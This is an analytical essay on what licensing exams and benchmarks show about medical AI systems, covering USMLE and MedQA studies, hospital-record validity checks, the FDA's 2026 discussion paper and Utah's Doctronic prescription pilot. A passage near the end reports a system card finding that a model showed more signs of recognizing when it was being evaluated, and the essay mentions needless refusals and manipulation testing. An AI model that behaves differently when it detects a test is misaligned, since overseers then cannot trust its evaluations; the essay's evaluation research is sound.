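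A person's skills also tend to go together, so the exam can test a sample of them and doesn't have to cover everything a good practitioner remembers. Steven Foster (2021) gave a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section to 16 lawyers whom a rating service had named among the best in their fields, and none would have passed. They hadn't studied and had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that lawyers can forget much of what the exam covers and still be very good at their jobs. A high score is a sign of ability in someone who has recently learned the subject in the ordinary way.

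Finally, examiners assume that candidates have common sense. No question on the USMLE tests whether a physician would suspect a typing error in an order for 100 oxycodone tablets at once, or would call a colleague when a patient's reaction made no sense. The bar exam doesn't test whether a lawyer would invent a court decision and cite it to a judge. Nearly everyone who finishes professional school would get such questions right, so they would take up time without distinguishing between candidates. Leaving them out is reasonable for human candidates, but an AI system could pass the same exam without the common sense, training or related skills that examiners take for granted.

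## What licensing exam scores show about AI systems

Researchers first gave ChatGPT questions from the US medical licensing exam only weeks after its release. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, used sample questions that the exam's sponsors had published in June 2022, left out those with images and entered the rest word for word. They reported that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three Steps, and news sites soon announced that AI had passed the exam.

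As with GPT-4's bar exam percentile, ChatGPT's result on the medical licensing exam depended on what researchers counted. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, one of the exam's sponsors, pointed out that ChatGPT had given no clear answer to about a third of the Step 1 questions. Its higher reported score, about 56 percent, left those questions out, but a human candidate gets no credit for a skipped question. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, ChatGPT scored 36 percent on Step 1, 57 percent on Step 2 and about 55 percent on Step 3, all below the roughly 60 percent that candidates usually need to pass.

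Yaneva and colleagues put 377 USMLE sample questions to ChatGPT three times each. It got 61 to 64 percent right on Step 1, 68 to 72 percent on Step 2 and 58 to 64 percent on Step 3. The researchers considered the first two results consistent with passing. They were more doubtful about Step 3, because its sample questions are easier than the real ones and leave out the simulated cases. Even on the first two Steps, ChatGPT did much worse than a typical first-time candidate from an accredited medical school, who scores about two standard deviations above the pass mark. No AI system had taken the actual exam, whose questions are secret.

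### A test that most models now pass

Most later results come from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE, drawn mainly from test-preparation websites. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score was 60.2 percent in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.1 percent in 2023. In the paper's own tests of 14 models, the best scored 94.7 percent. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, beat GPT-4.

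The leading models now score too close together on MedQA for the test to rank them. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent tester, gives the top three scores as 96.52, 96.38 and 96.37 percent, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is first. On MedQA's usual test set of about 1,300 questions, the gap between first and third is about two questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compared four leading models from 2025 on 793 real questions from two years of Japan's national medical exam, and found scores of 95.6 to 97.2 percent with no significant differences.

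Scores on MedQA may have little room left to improve, because even a system that knew everything in medicine would lose a few points to flawed questions. In 2024, Google had physicians review the test questions, and they judged about 7 percent unfit for use because the question lacked information, the answer key was wrong or more than one answer was defensible.

Exam questions therefore still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but not strong models from each other. Some newer tests do better. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a diagnostic safety test, distinguishes 140 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. Today's leading models would probably all reach the median score that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose for clinical AI. So although the choice between the pass mark and the median makes a large difference for people, it now makes almost none for the best AI systems.

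### Questions seen in training

A candidate who had read the questions and answers beforehand could pass a medical licensing exam without knowing much medicine. Researchers call it contamination when a language model's training text includes the exam questions, which can happen because models learn from enormous amounts of internet text.

Kung and colleagues largely avoided testing ChatGPT on questions it had seen in training, because its training data ended before the exam's sponsors published the sample questions. They also searched Google for a random selection of the questions and found no earlier copies. Newer models have trained on later text, so this safeguard no longer applies to them. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, DeepSeek answered 93 percent of the Step 2 sample questions correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that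 the models may have seen the questions in training. MedQA's questions are even more likely to have appeared in training data, since they were public by 2020.

In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 for memorization by giving it the first part of each official practice question. They found no sign that it could reproduce the rest almost word for word. GPT-4 also scored about 87 percent on both the free sample questions and the sponsors' paid practice exams, which are less likely to be on the open internet. These results are fairly good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the questions, but it may still have learned some answers from websites that discuss the same questions in other words.

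New questions test medical knowledge better than questions the models may have memorized. For a study led by the University of Oxford, physicians wrote ten medical scenarios that no model could have seen. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models from 2024 named at least one relevant condition in 95 percent of attempts. The conditions were common, so the task was easier than much of the USMLE, but memorized questions can't explain the result. Exposure to exam questions during training probably inflates exam scores somewhat, but the models still know a lot of medicine.

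A licensing body could write new questions for each test, as the USMLE's sponsors already do, but keeping them secret is harder when the test-taker is software. A person leaves the exam with only what she remembers, while a company that runs the model on its own servers receives a copy of every question. The licensing body would have to run a locked copy of the system itself or discard the questions after each use.

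### Help from the answer options

Multiple-choice questions list the right answer, so a candidate who doesn't know it can sometimes still pick it. One wrong option may be absurd, or the right one may use words that often appear in medical texts near the symptoms described in the question.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on this. They replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so a system now had to reject all the treatments listed. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered those 68 in both forms.

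All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both work through a problem at length before answering, dropped the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 percent and o3-mini from 96 to 79 percent. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. Llama 3.3 fell from 81 to 43 percent, which would turn a comfortable pass into a failure.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't give the changed questions to physicians, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to AI. People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is correct, partly because they have learned from other exams that it rarely is. Scores fell least for the models that reason at length. Most current models do this, so their scores would probably fall less than those of the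 older models did.

Other evidence on answer options is mixed. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) attributes most of the models' accuracy to the answer choices. But Kung and colleagues also asked ChatGPT their questions without options. With unclear answers counted as wrong, it scored 45, 54 and 62 percent on the three Steps, slightly better overall than with the options. Physicians graded these free answers, and their grading may have been more lenient than scoring against an answer key.

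An exam format can understate a system's ability. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models judged how urgently patients in 17 scenarios needed care. They were right 63.6 percent of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1 percent without it.

A licensing body could avoid most of these problems by testing what the job requires. A physician who treats pain after surgery writes an order herself, rather than choosing from five orders, one of which must be right. Sometimes the correct decision is not to prescribe oxycodone or a similar drug.

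### From exam questions to hospital records

An exam question includes the facts needed to answer it and omits most others. A hospital record might contain old diagnoses, abandoned treatments and pages of normal test results. Assuming that a high score on exam questions predicts performance on such records is extrapolation.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, directly checked construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure, in this case medical knowledge that a model can apply to patients. They reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60 percent relied on public question sets built from medical exams. MedQA was the most common of these sets, so they tested it against records from a large academic hospital.

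The researchers took the correct answer to each MedQA question, usually a drug or a diagnosis, and looked up its standard medical code. They then searched the hospital's records for ten notes in which a physician had included the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, the part of a note that records the physician's conclusions and next steps. For example, they paired a question whose answer was a particular antibiotic with ten real patients whose physicians had recorded that antibiotic. Seven models answered the exam questions and made the matching decisions for the real patients.

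The researchers' main measure, which they call α, is the chance that a model is right about a real case if it answered the matching exam question correctly:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

If exam answers predicted real decisions perfectly, α would be close to 1. The last column of the table below shows roughly how often each model was right about real cases when it got the matching exam question wrong. This column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper.

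| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases after a correct exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
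| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Every model did worse on real cases than on the exam, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on the hospital records, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the records. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam accuracy and accuracy on real cases is about −0.06, or essentially none. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the result does not support using exam scores to choose between them.

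Alaa and colleagues also argue that a correct exam answer is weak evidence of how a model will do on the matching real cases, because α is only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on the records. This seems too pessimistic. The overall figure includes the cases where the model had answered the exam question correctly, so it is fairer to compare α with accuracy on the cases where it had answered incorrectly. PMY MedLlama was right in about 45 percent of real cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and in only about 9 percent when it had answered incorrectly. For most of the models, then, the exam gave useful information about which topics they knew, but not about how well they would do overall or which model was best.

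The researchers also compared the content of the exam with the content of hospital work. They sorted exam questions and hospital notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA contains too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. They then used a standard medical vocabulary to count the distinct medical concepts in each text, and found far more in the hospital notes. Other research has found that irrelevant details distract language models, so the extra concepts could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

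The study tested old models, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which may account for much of its low score. Patients who receive the same drug can have little else in common, so some of the matches were probably poor. The answer key was whatever the hospital's physicians had recorded, although another treatment might have been just as good. The exact percentages therefore don't mean much for current models, but researchers could repeat the method with those models. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals check tests against their own records in this way and publish the results, which they could do without sharing patient data.

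No study of AI systems is equivalent to the Pennsylvania studies that linked physicians' exam scores to patients' deaths. This comparison with hospital records provides no evidence that a model with a higher exam score makes better decisions.

### When patients have to describe their own symptoms

A hospital record at least contains information a professional has collected, whereas patients who consult an AI system directly have to decide what to tell it. Bean and colleagues studied this situation in a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults.

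Three physicians wrote the ten scenarios, which described everyday symptoms along with some irrelevant details. They agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other physicians listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. Participants in three groups had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Each group provided 600 responses.

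The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios to the models without any participants involved.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone, which could identify a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. In their final answers, participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the level of care about equally well and was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

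Some of the loss occurred because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More of the loss came afterward. The models suggested a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants included only about half of those suggestions in their final answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34 percent of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39 percent were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

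Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which gave credit if any listed condition was relevant. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too distressed to.

The researchers then tested whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, compared the models' scores on them with the participants' results in each scenario, and found the two largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients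 named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, but their success in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

An AI system could probably avoid some of these failures by taking a better history. A physician asks about a stiff neck even if the patient doesn't mention one. The USMLE no longer tests history-taking. Supervisors can observe it during a physician's residency, but an AI system that passes the exam hasn't done a residency.

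### Newer models and more experienced users

No one appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with 2026 models, but several related studies suggest that parts of the result would change.

People with medical training get much more out of language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to work with or without a model. Those with one chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about a third of the time. Adding a supporting citation reduced the share of wrong advice they resisted from 92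 to 35 percent. Both studies used written cases, so the users didn't have to work out which of their own symptoms mattered.

Current models also seem less sensitive to how patients express themselves. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports on 115,200 requests to eight models. Its main conclusion, that a patient's way of writing does not change the diagnosis, is based on five leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Contradictory advice like that in the brain hemorrhage case is therefore less likely today. However, every message included the patient's main complaint and a history of the illness, so the study is less informative about patients who leave out something important.

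*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, especially in the most dangerous cases. An AI system can evidently recall the textbook signs of respiratory failure and still fail to recommend hospital care.

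### Uneven skills

Licensing exams rely on the fact that human skills tend to be correlated, so someone who can solve the hard questions can usually solve the easy ones. Yaneva and colleagues tested whether this was true of ChatGPT by comparing its answers with the share of human candidates who had answered each question correctly. The correlations were only 0.22 on Step 1, 0.23 on Step 2 and 0.03 on Step 3. ChatGPT also got 32 percent of the questions on statistics, research ethics and regulation right, compared with 67 percent of the other questions.

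That was an early model, but later ones are uneven too. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, gave 21 models 29 cases in stages, as a physician would receive the information. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, but the models did poorly at the earlier step of listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. This combination would be strange in a physician, who would normally reach a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives. It would also be dangerous in practice, because the list determines which tests a patient gets.

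Progress has also been uneven. The best MedQA score has risen by 34.5 percentage points since 2022. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about the findings of medical research papers, *From Small to Large* reports a best score of 81.6 percent in 2026, almost the same as GPT-4's 81.2 percent in 2023. In psychiatry, *MentalHospital* (2026) found that the best model built for medicine trailed medical trainees by 27 points on objective measures of clinical skill, though some models expressed empathy better than experienced clinicians.

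A system's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. When Yaneva and colleagues asked ChatGPT 377 questions three times each, it gave both right and wrong answers to 76 of them (20 percent). Human candidates answer each question only once because they would remember it the second time. An AI system can answer without any memory of earlier attempts, so a licensing body could ask it every question many times and require the right answer on nearly every attempt.

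Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's safety tests, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Recognizing an exam can't raise a knowledge score much, because the system still has to know the answers, such as the right dose of oxycodone. But it could affect the results of tests of whether a system follows rules or asks for help when it should.

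### What failing and passing can still establish

Defenders of exams can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a failing score is informative because it reveals missing knowledge. Michael Kane made a similar argument about exams for people.

Exams still screen out weak models. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models the sample versions of four professional certification exams in privacy and AI governance. On the US privacy law exam, GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent, while the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored 63.3 percent and failed. That result would be useful to a company considering a cheap model for advice on privacy law.

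Failing an exam can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 100 AI systems apply for a license to prescribe, and 20 of them are safe enough. All 20 pass the exam, but so do 70 of the 80 unsafe ones. Every system that fails is therefore unsafe, while passing raises a system's chance of being safe only from 20 percent to about 22 percent, because just 20 of the 90 that pass are safe.

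A failure can also be misleading. Kung's group and another led by Aidan Gilson gave ChatGPT 3.5 nearly the same Step 1 sample questions. Kung's group found that it answered 36 percent correctly, while Gilson's found 64 percent, largely because it gave Kung's group so many unclear answers. A licensing body that used Kung's procedure would have failed a system that could apparently pass. A misleading failure is easier to fix than a misleading pass, since the developer has good reason to find out what went wrong and apply again.

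If the questions are new, passing a licensing exam shows that the tested version has a good deal of medical knowledge and can apply it when someone else has set out the facts. Repeating the exam is also an easy way to check an update, because a sudden drop in the score would show that the new version has lost knowledge the old one had. The results by topic may be more useful than the total, as they were for most of the models in Alaa and colleagues' study.

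The human pass mark of about 60 percent is a poor minimum standard for AI systems because it excludes almost none of the leading ones, which score well above 90 percent. A licensing body could instead test the knowledge needed for safe prescribing and require near-perfect answers. If a system answered 300 new and varied questions about opioid safety without a serious mistake, its true error rate on such questions would probably be below 1 percent. This would be a much stricter test of knowledge than any physician has to pass, but it would not show how well the system treats patients.

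## Supervised practice and tests designed for AI systems

A new medical graduate has passed two Steps of the USMLE but has never been responsible for a patient. Residency programs hand over that responsibility gradually. The national accreditor of residencies distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervisor is usually in the room; under indirect supervision, the supervisor is available to help; and under oversight, the supervisor reviews the care afterward. A resident might at first propose an oxycodone order for a supervisor to approve, and later write orders that the supervisor first sees on rounds the next morning.

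Supervisors oversee a resident less closely on a particular task once they trust her with it. That trust depends partly on what she knows, and partly on whether she notices missing information and calls for help when a case is beyond her. Exams test those last two skills poorly because the questions supply the facts and she can't ask anyone for help.

Both academic proposals for licensing clinical AI include a supervised period, which Bressman and colleagues call an AI "residency". Supervisors could measure how often a system makes serious errors with real patients, how well it handles an incomplete history, and whether it hands over the cases it should. They could also measure how people use its advice, because in the Oxford experiment much of the benefit of the models' knowledge was lost at that stage.

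Unlike a medical resident, who learns from each correction, an AI system that its developer has locked repeats a mistake until the developer changes the system. Its supervised period is therefore closer to a long test than to training, and it can be a much better test than a residency. Fifty clinics that each write 60 prescriptions a day could check 3,000 of the system's decisions in one day. If they found no serious errors, its rate of serious errors would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

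### The FDA's competency-based approach

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026 describes in some detail how such testing might work. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states that it sets no expectations about evidence for future applications and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance, but that could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later.

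The paper draws on how medicine evaluates physicians, who aren't tested on every situation they might meet. It is likewise impossible to test every input to a system that accepts free text, so the FDA suggests sampling a device's abilities, confirming the results in more realistic settings and continuing to check after the device is sold. How much of this evaluation a device would need depends on its position on a two-axis grid.

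One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information without directing anyone (such as a heart disease risk score), to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports several of the FDA's examples.

| What the software does | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
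|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises a person with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Software that ordered oxycodone without a clinician would rank near the top of both axes. A chatbot that only gave advice about oxycodone could still rank high because, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The agency would also judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. It is considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to check the output.

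The grid is a sensible way to rank devices, but a company can't yet use it to plan a study. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each region would require, how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for medical devices, or which generative AI functions count as devices.

### Ten things to benchmark

The first stage of testing, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would run large numbers of cases through the device without involving patients. It would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the foundation model. The paper lists ten elements, and the regulator and the company would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk.

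| Group | Element | What a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case gets worse; too little and too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift in a long conversation; needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
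| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; noticing implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the patient understands; empathy; pressure on the patient |
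| Generalizability | Reliability | The same answer when a tester repeats or rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic behavior | Planning and using tools | Noticing when a tool fails; stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

The USMLE concentrates on clinical knowledge, with some analysis and arithmetic. Examiners take most of the other elements for granted in a person. A physician who has finished medical school will rarely give a different dose because someone reworded the question, and nobody can talk her into forgetting that she is a physician. The list therefore matches the known weaknesses of AI systems better than a licensing exam does. Counting needless refusals as failures also keeps a developer from making a system look safe by having it decline anything difficult.

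A regulator that adopted this list of elements as a standard would have to set a pass mark for each and decide whether good communication can make up for bad arithmetic. It would also need tests that developers haven't seen, since public benchmarks can leak into training data, as the FDA acknowledges. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test sets and carry out part of the assessment. Any grader, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the device company and the model developer.

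### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks can't show how a device will work in a busy clinic, so the second stage is what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five forms, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device handles inputs from past patients. Developers may add artificial cases where real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases, but the evaluators record its output and keep it out of the patients' care.
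3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients who consult the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing whether the device or a person produced the work.
5. In a prospective study, the device takes part in the care of patients whom researchers enroll and follow. Some of these studies would be randomized trials.

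The FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study. Whether a device needs one depends on what retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would miss. Old records already contain the answers to questions that a physician thought to ask, so a retrospective evaluation can't show whether the device would have asked them. A shadow deployment works well for counting disagreements with clinicians, but if the device would have chosen a lower dose of oxycodone, it can't show whether that dose would have left the patient in pain. It also can't show how patients or clinicians would have reacted to the device's advice. These omissions may matter little for a device that reads scans. But for a system that talks to patients and then prescribes, they include most of the job, which only a prospective study can test.

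### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterward

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device closely afterward. The company might rerun the original benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The agency asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, health care institutions, clinicians and others.

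Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that relying more on monitoring and less on studies before sale would save companies money before they have any revenue, and those companies are its clients. The argument is stronger for rare errors, which a study of ordinary size will miss, than for common ones, which a company could find before exposing the public to them.

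Lenz, who also advises device companies, doubts that much will change. The FDA has said before that data collected after sale can fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such data in place of earlier evidence. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the proposed monitoring, while the testing before sale appears to fit within its existing ones. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a broader worry among some legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States have traditionally decided who may practice medicine.

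### What the comments disagreed about

Many of the more than 500 comments concerned the grid and the question of who should be responsible for a device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risk, but not as a new way to classify devices. The Chamber worries that a small difference in how someone describes a device could move it across a line and greatly increase the requirements, and that companies would then design around the lines instead of reducing the risk. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, which seems fair because the FDA itself accepts that there is no sharp boundary between informing people and directing them.

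The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares a patient for a later appointment is safer than one that tells her to change a dose now. But the Oxford experiment supports the FDA's concern, because its participants struggled to identify the models' correct suggestions, and a clinician would presumably do much better.

The American Telemedicine Association's advocacy arm endorses the grid but wants the FDA to regulate devices according to their clinical function and risk, whatever technology they use (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It also wants the agency to compare devices with the care patients would realistically get otherwise, which may be none.

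Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and clinicians asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This conflicts at least partly with the idea of moving evidence-gathering from before sale to after. Once a device is in use, the clinic has the patients and their records, so the developer can't do all the monitoring alone.

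### HealthBench and MedHELM

Researchers have built tests that cover several of the FDA's elements. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. The system being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with clinicians. Physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, with positive points for what a good reply should contain and negative points for what it should not. A language model checks the reply against the list, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

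Suppose a patient writes that she has taken an extra oxycodone tablet and feels sleepy. An invented scoring list might give 10 points for telling her to get emergency help, 5 for asking what else she has taken, and minus 8 for suggesting a glass of wine to help her relax. A reply that did all three would earn 7 of 15 points, or 47 percent, while one that only asked the question would earn 33 percent. The first reply gets the higher score despite its dangerous suggestion of wine, which is the usual problem with compensatory scoring.

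OpenAI's o3 scored 60 percent at the benchmark's release, and its older GPT-4o scored 32 percent. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, GPT-5 reached 46 percent in August 2025, compared with 32 percent for o3. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance. When OpenAI counted only the worst of 16 replies to each message, o3's score fell by about a third. This measure is useful to a licensing body because a patient gets only one reply, which may be worse than the average.

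OpenAI has a conflict of interest in HealthBench, because it wrote the test, supplied the model that grades it and entered its own models. The company did check the grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks clinicians give chatbots, such as advising on a case or drafting documents.

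MedHELM, which Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford released in 2025, tests a wider range of work. With clinicians' help, the researchers sorted medical work into 121 tasks, from writing a discharge note to scheduling, and covered them with 35 benchmarks. The nine models they tested scored highest on writing clinical notes (0.73 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) and lower on supporting clinical decisions (0.56 to 0.72) and administrative work (0.53 to 0.63). Because scores vary this much by type of work, the breakdown is more informative than an overall rank.

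Unlike the USMLE, neither benchmark has a pass mark or defines a minimally competent candidate. A score of 60 percent on HealthBench means that a reply met a good share of what physicians wanted, but nobody has worked out what score is safe. Both benchmarks also rely heavily on material that developers can obtain. They have the advantage of requiring the system to produce an answer instead of choosing one. But HealthBench scores a single reply to a conversation someone else wrote, so it does not test whether the system would have asked the right questions earlier. A licensing body could use such benchmarks to decide which systems may begin supervised practice, but it would still need to require that practice before granting a license.

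### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried something close to supervised practice. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions with its AI system under a 12-month agreement. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend particular rules for a product for a limited time but, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing.

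*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a chatbot that renews prescriptions. A patient tells the chatbot about her medication and history. It checks a national pharmacy database, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as oxycodone.

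The physician's role shrinks in three phases, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Renewals the system has already issued | Soon afterward |
| 3 | A random sample | Afterward |

These phases closely resemble the three levels of supervision in a residency. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, adds that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone in that class, and that the later sample is about 10 percent. The state says the system must also show consistent safety before it moves on.

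If all 250 renewals in a class were free of serious errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2 percent. That may be good enough for a drug that is hard to misuse, but it is weak evidence for one that can cause a stroke or a dangerous bleed if nobody notices an abnormal test result. Requiring more renewals for riskier drugs would fit the FDA's grid better than requiring the same number for every class.

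The 10 percent sample has a similar limitation. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions in a month and made ten serious errors, there would be about a 35 percent chance that the sample included none of them. Reviewers would find more errors if they oversampled patients who have kidney disease or take several drugs, and kept a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### What the pilot's results show

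After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed the cases where its system and a physician disagreed, and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. The update does not give the number of disagreements. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might manipulate the system, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

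The lack of incidents is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every prescription at the time. It shows that the system and the physicians were safe together, and is much weaker evidence of what the system would have done alone. The disagreements are more important data, and an independent reviewer, rather than the company, should rate them.

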